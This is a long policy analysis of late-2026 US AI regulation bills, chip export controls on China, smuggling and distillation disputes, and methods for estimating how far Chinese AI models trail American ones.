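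Pressure for rules also came from inside Trump's coalition. Days before Trump cancelled the signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

### The bills of late 2026

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with stricter requirements for larger developers. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophe and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He used the race to argue for regulation, which few Republicans had done a year earlier.

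*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because AI helped someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading on the forum LessWrong.

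Agreement was still distant in September. Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), while the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had their own bill and pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on it (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A draft bill written by Anthropic leaked in October, and the company promised changes after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

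By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would require of developers.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without setting binding safety standards |
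| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Over eighteen months, proposals in Congress went from a ten-year ban on almost all state AI law to a three-year override of state laws on AI development, and then to no override in the leading bills. The bills have lost some support as a result. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican backing any of the three. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the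 bills' chances of a hearing, but Trump could still veto them.

Supporters of these bills argue more from the dangers of AI than from competition with China. In September, Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress had already failed once by letting social media companies regulate themselves. Opponents rely on the race with China. Sacks' complaint about federal approval of new models applies most clearly to the MONITOR Act, which requires such approval.

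The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting its regulator require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people in charge of AI research. The second requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

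### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument against AI regulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks. He argues that this can be true only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and being first adds more to security than careless speed takes away.

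His evidence that leads don't last comes mostly from test scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He attributes this to the falling cost of matching an existing model, to published research and weights, and to researchers who change jobs. Reaching the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

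Some of Abiri's figures make his case look stronger than it is. The gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but by then the best models were all so close to full marks that the exam could no longer separate them. His opponents can also point to American advantages that are harder to copy than a model. By Abiri's own figures, the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

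A short lead is less valuable, as Abiri says, but delay is also more likely to erase it, as Sacks argues. Even a temporary lead can be worth having. If an American company builds a model that is very good at hacking six months before anyone else does, banks and power companies have six months to repair their software. That benefit depends on somebody using the time for repairs, as the postponed order would have arranged, so it is a reason both to be first and to provide early access.

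### How much rules slow companies down

The second assumption matters most to Congress, because it is the one a bill's wording can change. The best evidence that rules slow innovation comes from Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Abiri himself cites estimates from American banking that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

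Cost estimates for AI laws are less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated that the European Union's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank whose data the Center had used, replied that the calculation applied the costs of high-risk systems to a much broader range of AI. The Act has also changed a great deal since 2021, so neither side's figures help much in judging an American bill.

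Abiri's evidence that good rules cost little is mixed. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues convincingly that Europe trails in technology mainly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy. He also cites a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision, after which participants raised 15 percent more money. But such schemes partly relax the normal rules, and companies choose whether to apply. He presents a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

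His example from medicine even helps his opponents. After Congress set deadlines and let the Food and Drug Administration charge fees to pay for reviewers, the agency's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator can be much faster than an underfunded one, but 9.9 months is still longer than America's lead over China by Mahmood's estimate.

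The expense of compliance is probably minor for frontier developers, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can pay people to write safety reports. Delay could lose it a lead, so bills that impose delay should be judged differently from those that don't. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident within 72 hours doesn't hold up a release. Requiring approval before release might delay it by days or by most of a year, depending on how many qualified reviewers the government employs, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough of them. A member of Congress worried about both China and safety could do a lot for both by funding the reviewers and setting a deadline for their decisions.

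### China has rules too

The argument also assumes that Chinese companies are free of such burdens. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's reasoning model caused alarm in Washington, Sacks wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and he added that China obviously would not.

China regulated AI before the United States did. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, they have also had to label what their models generate. Biden's order mostly required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results, and they did not need approval.

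These rules did cause delays. The search company Baidu held back its chatbot Ernie for roughly six months in 2023 while officials assessed it, according to research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. Approvals then became routine, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. DeepSeek built its model under this system, so a country can evidently require review before release and still close much of the gap.

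China's example refutes the claim that it has no AI rules, but it doesn't show that American rules would be easy on companies. Beijing removed the strictest parts of its 2023 draft, including a general licensing requirement, because it wanted the industry to grow. Companies don't need an assessment for research, internal use or products they sell only abroad. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The assessments are also largely about political content, so they are a poor guide to how long it would take to test whether a model could help build a weapon.

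### Whether speed brings security

Abiri's last assumption is the hardest to test. The argument for it is the same one that defenders of decisive advantage make. A more modest version is that America is safer if it has the better tools for cyber defence and intelligence. Vice President JD Vance made a political version of the argument in Paris in 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were already using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

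Abiri answers that rushing out AI models without safeguards also helps America's adversaries. If Chinese companies reach the same abilities within months, and criminals can download them soon afterwards, an American company that rushes out a poorly protected model lets everyone misuse those abilities sooner. His argument is persuasive for models that developers publish or thieves steal, but less so for a model that a company keeps behind its own defences and offers only to customers it can monitor.

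The strength of the race argument against regulation depends on the rule. A requirement to guard a model's weights against theft would slow a developer a little but protect the American lead, so the race argument supports it. Testing for dangerous abilities before release takes some time but may prevent an attack, so it is worth having unless the wait is long. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act are harder to reconcile with the race, because they would deliberately slow American companies without obliging China to do the same. Supporters of those limits have to show either that Beijing would accept similar ones or that an uncontrolled American AI is a greater danger to Americans than a Chinese lead.

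## The argument over selling chips to China

Members of Congress mostly use the race with China to defend policies that would speed America up. Export controls, which forbid the sale of listed technology abroad or require a licence for it, are meant to slow China down. Both sides of the dispute over these controls say that America must win, but they disagree about which policy would help it do so. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China needed advanced American chips "to surpass us in AI". Three months later, Jensen Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

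### What the rules restrict

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to powerful AI chips, to the machines for making advanced chips, and to help from Americans in running the factories. The rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Without that provision, they would not have covered Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

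A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. For the best chips, officials start from a presumption of denial, which amounts to a ban. They review applications for other chips on their merits. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen the controls a great deal without a vote in Congress.

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by a score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. At first BIS restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips very fast, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the base model for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed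 Washington in January 2025. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scores only about 2,370 but has very fast memory. The H20 is therefore poor for training models but good for running them.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July after Huang lobbied Trump in person, according to Phenomenal World. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Howard Lutnick. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from the sales, but Chinese officials soon told companies not to buy the chip.

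On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia could send China no more than half the number of H200s it sold at home, and a laboratory in the United States had to test them first. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but bringing the chips into the United States for testing let the government charge a 25 percent import tariff.

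Few chips reached China for months. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), though The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that he had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In August Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

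Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It announced the halt on November 17, a week after Huang resigned as chief executive. He had come under scrutiny for his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was chief executive again by the time he testified in December.

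Meanwhile, the government was closing a larger gap. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing on the same scoring system. That equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the total can span several linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

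BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

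### Pottinger's case against selling

Pottinger testified on January 14, 2026, the week BIS published its H200 rules. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), he granted that China had brilliant engineers, plenty of data, subsidised electricity and cleverly designed apps. But he said it lacked computing power, because it could neither buy the best chips nor make them in quantity. He called this "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States" and argued that selling the H200 would relieve it.

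Pottinger organised his evidence around three "myths". The first was that China's chips had nearly caught up. Huang had told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say it was "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger answered with an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden White House, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire drew on Huawei's own product plans, which makes the estimate more credible. However, it compares single chips and shows little about how many each country can make.

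Pottinger also quoted Chinese AI scientists who had met at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, a period that ends almost exactly at China's 2030 deadline. Lin cited the shortage of computing power, so Pottinger could fairly argue that selling chips would raise the odds. Chinese scientists have a motive to stress the shortage, since their government subsidizes efforts to relieve it, but these scientists were also speaking against their employers' commercial interest in looking strong.

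The second myth was that China would become "addicted" to American chips, as Lutnick hoped. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". The third myth was that America had already lost. Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the H200 decision, close the remote-access gap and push the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China chipmaking machines that American companies can't sell.

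His military argument is weaker than his commercial one. He compared selling the H200 to selling the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. But a submarine's propulsion has one use, while most buyers of H200s would be companies like ByteDance. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, said in *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, that he assumes any chip that reaches a Chinese company also reaches the military. He may be right, but an army that needs a few thousand chips to guide drones or plan strikes can probably get them from smugglers whatever Congress does. Companies that need hundreds of thousands to train frontier models have a much harder time.

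### The case for selling

Huang and David Sacks argue that China will have AI chips either way, and that it is better for America if they come from Nvidia. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another company's chips takes a lot of work. As long as Chinese developers use CUDA, their models run best on American hardware, including the open-weight models that people download in other countries. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve Huawei's software, and Huawei will have a complete product to sell to the rest of the world and the revenue to design better chips.

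Part of this has happened. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers now have customers who used to prefer Nvidia, and those customers have to make the Chinese chips work.

China's dependence on American chips is useful only if it lasts. Chinese buyers have known since 2022 that Washington can cut off supply, and the on-and-off sales of the H20 in 2025 reminded them. The Chinese government might therefore let its companies use Nvidia chips for now while funding a domestic replacement, as Wei described. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on China remaining a customer.

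Huang has an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but Pottinger's side has business allies too, since American AI developers benefit when their Chinese competitors are short of chips.

### How fast China's chip industry would grow

The two sides disagree about how quickly China's chip industry would grow with and without export controls. Suppose Nvidia sells China chips with 100 units of computing power. If Chinese factories are already making and selling all they can, China's total computing power rises by about 100 units. If the imports replace 60 units that Chinese factories would have made, the total rises by only 40, and the factories lose the income and experience they would have gained from making those chips.

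Yao's remark about production capacity suggests that the first case was closer to the truth in early 2026. So does the smuggling, because buyers wouldn't pay a premium for contraband chips if good legal ones were plentiful. In the short run, Pottinger is probably right that most of the chips America sells to China add to what China has.

Beijing's conduct is the best evidence for the other side. Technopolis News, a minor outlet, reports that China refused most H200 deliveries, and quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. The refusal suggests that Chinese officials believe, as Sacks does, that Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back over the years. If it was Beijing that required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s abroad, it got the computing power while protecting the home market.

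Sacks's argument applies to bans on selling finished chips, which give Chinese chipmakers more customers. It hardly applies to bans on selling the machines that make chips, which limit how much those chipmakers can produce. Someone who wanted to keep China dependent on Nvidia would sell it chips but not machines, a combination that few people in Congress have argued for.

Nobody has measured the growth rates that would settle the argument. Measuring them would require data on how many orders Chinese chipmakers turn away and whether they cut investment when American chips were on sale. The H200 was on sale too briefly, and in too small numbers, to show this.

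### Smuggling

In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on China's theft of US technology. Quaggin's *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead* reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted the founder of DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips". Moolenaar also cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. Rosen quotes him calling it potentially the largest export control violation in American history.

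There is strong evidence that smuggling happens. A Texas businessman pleaded guilty in 2025 in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The $2.5 billion case was still an allegation when Moolenaar raised it, but if prosecutors prove it, that scheme alone moved about as much as Nvidia legally sold China in the third quarter of 2026. A federal indictment also alleges that Megaspeed helped divert chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), though the company denies wrongdoing. Huang first admitted that smuggling happens when he testified to the Senate in December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

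The total is much less certain. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The low figure would be a minor problem, but the high one would be enough for several large training runs.

Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but doesn't say what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it quotes, thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the developers may have rented many of the chips rather than smuggled them, and the November rule would do more than arrests to prevent such training.

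### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American developers routinely do this with their own models. The complaint to Congress is that Chinese companies secretly distill American models, against the terms of service.

Mahmood gave the committee the most detailed account. Anthropic had reported over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and others of using its models to write answers, filter training data and stand in for human raters. The committee had concluded in 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to build R1.

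Anthropic's figures are good evidence that someone was copying on a large scale, because the company can see the accounts on its service. But outsiders have to trust it about who was behind those accounts, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is large enough to matter, since DeepSeek taught several smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples from R1, a twentieth of the number Anthropic counted.

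Other parts of the case are weaker. DeepSeek's V3 model often calls itself ChatGPT, which Mahmood cited as evidence, but a model could pick up that habit from the many ChatGPT-written texts on the web without anyone querying OpenAI. He also argued that Chinese models trail American ones by such a steady interval that independent work was "highly unlikely" to explain it. A steady interval would also be expected if Chinese developers read American papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and have less computing power. Congress would need to know how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, which Mahmood admitted was hard to estimate. The term "unlawful" is also doubtful, because breaking a company's terms of service is not always a crime and courts have not settled who owns a model's answers.

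The best-proven theft Mahmood described was by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than two thousand pages, including details of how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood also claimed that foreign governments regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but he based this on what unnamed insiders believe.

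Mahmood wanted security standards for AI companies and a federal task force on distillation. People on either side of the chip dispute could accept both. Distillation can also make chip controls less effective, because a company that learns from a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to match it.

### The bills

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
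| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another arms-embargoed country | Passed the Senate in October 2025 inside its defence bill, 77 to 20. Negotiators removed it from the final act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, 42 to 2. Now in the House's final defence bill |
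| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | In the House's final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | In the House's final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to renting chips over the internet | Passed the House in January 2026, 369 to 22. The final defence bill has a similar requirement |

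The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, was based on the simplest form of the race argument, that Americans should get chips first when they are scarce. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

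Supporters turned to the defence bill again in 2026. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*), and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move to include all three measures now in the final text. The defence bill then ran into opposition over the war in Iran. The House passed its version by only 216 to 212, and Democrats blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

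On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, gave the chip measures the last approval they needed. House leaders had the complete bill ready five days later and could hold a vote within the week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate and Trump would still have to agree. Huang, who had fought the GAIN AI Act, now told Banks he was in favour.

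Congress moved mainly because of the Megaspeed affair. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the measures gained momentum after revelations of Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The affair is a good reason to scrutinize Nvidia's compliance, but it provides no evidence about how fast Huawei would grow, so the vote, if it comes, won't mean that Pottinger has won the argument on that point.

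The bill would also change less than its supporters suggest. The administration already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, so the bill's 18-month ban would mostly stop Trump from changing his mind. Sales of the H200, which Pottinger most wanted to stop, could still be approved case by case. Congress would have 30 days to try to block a licence, but it has never stopped an arms sale with a similar power, because the president can veto the resolution.

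The MATCH Act probably matters most, because it deals with chip production. It gives allies 150 days to align their rules with American ones, and it covers machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. An earlier draft banned these companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. McGuire says the act would still stop the export of several important tools that China can buy today.

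### What the controls have done so far

The controls have made computing power scarce and expensive for Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder and the scientists at Tsinghua all said so, and smugglers profit from the shortage. The limits on chipmaking machines have done the most lasting damage, because China's leading chipmaker still can't produce the most advanced chips in volume.

Export controls have not kept Chinese companies from building good models. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so its success shows that the first version of the rules had a gap. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it argues that DeepSeek either did without American chips, which would make the controls pointless, or got them illegally, which would mean the controls don't work. The controls can also slow Chinese companies without stopping them, which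 is all that most of their defenders now promise.

The objection that controls push China towards self-reliance is partly right. Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, and Chinese AI companies now buy Chinese chips that they once ignored. But by Pottinger's count China had put about $145 billion into the industry since 2014, eight years before the controls began, and the 2017 plan already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. (He adds the two sums to say that China has "already spent" four times what Congress gave American chipmakers in 2022. Excluding the money only set aside, China had spent less than three times as much.) The controls probably strengthened China's existing push for self-reliance, while the limits on chipmaking machines made that goal more difficult to reach.

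Export controls have cost America less than Nvidia feared. The bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that backlogged orders for newer chips would make up for it. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of what it can't sell to China. If supply catches up with demand, losing Chinese customers will reduce Nvidia's sales, and by then Huawei may have had several years to improve. The controls therefore look better to people who think the next few years will decide the race than to people who expect it to last for decades.

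## How far behind Chinese models are

Defenders of export controls say the controls keep Chinese AI behind, so the size of the gap matters to their case, and even more to the claim that China could take the lead by 2030. In April 2026, Mahmood told Congress that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. Other estimates from that spring range from two to eight months, sometimes for the same model.

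### Counting in months

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding the first American model that scored at least as high as a given Chinese model on a set of tests, then subtracting one release date from the other. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applies this method to open-weight models and closed ones, which customers can use but not download, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. His comparison is a fairly good measure of the gap between Chinese and American models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

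Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

The gap between the same two models can also be measured in other ways. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's customers could already use the model on October 23, which makes the gap 52 days. Raschka's main figure is 93 days, or about three months, because he counts to December 3, the day he published that figure. All of these figures are correct. Moonshot took 52 days to match an American product, and in early December the best model anyone could download was as good as an American one from 93 days earlier.

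When the gap is measured up to the present, it grows by a day every day, then falls suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights were released in late July. If no other open model had improved on it, the gap would have reached about 190 days by November 3 and dropped to 64 the next day. A gap quoted in months therefore needs a date, because the figure can change so much overnight.

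A gap in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. On December 3 the top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. If American progress speeds up, a three-month gap will mean a larger difference in ability.

### Two months or eight

The US government's estimates of the gap are higher. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks Artificial Analysis scores, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind.

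CAISI borrowed its method from the scoring of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model has even odds on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

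Most of the difference between two months and eight seems to come from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three published sets of competition mathematics, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was about as wide on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with mostly secret questions. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard. However, its parent agency, NIST, describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and outsiders can't check a score on a private test.

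CAISI's next result was better for China. In June, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, it matched an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer gap in cybersecurity that autumn. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By Raschka's rule the gap would be six months, counted from April, because GPT-5.4 never reached 160. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

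Epoch's figure differs from Raschka's partly because Epoch published on October 16, after the gap had had months to grow and a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared.

The gap also depends on the ability being tested. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind two American models. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testers, used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best American models exploited 20 of them to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between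 28 and 29. That May, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It concluded that the gap had effectively closed, which is too strong. Top scores on the site are around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons. The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent without any model changing. People who vote on everyday questions also can't easily tell which model would be better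 at a week of programming.

### What the tests miss

Developers on both sides train their models to do well on well-known tests, and they choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. That suggests that developers of open models tune more heavily to public tests, or that questions leak into their training data. But private tests also tend to be newer and harder, so some of the difference may be because open models are weaker at harder work.

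Training on a rival's outputs, the subject of the distillation complaints to Congress, could also inflate scores. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on similar questions and badly on unfamiliar ones. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese column on Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes a rough test of how much China depends on distillation. After Kimi K3, Chinese developers released little of note for two months, just as American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation. Many people decided that Chinese progress had come from copying. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a test of programming agents, less than a point below Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This is some evidence that Chinese developers can improve without access to American models, though Moonshot may have collected the answers it needed before the defences were strengthened.

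American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Raschka points out that they may have reached a given score earlier in private, which could add months to the gap. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Even a short delay affects the measured gap. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its partners on September 30, 2026, and to the public 13 days later.

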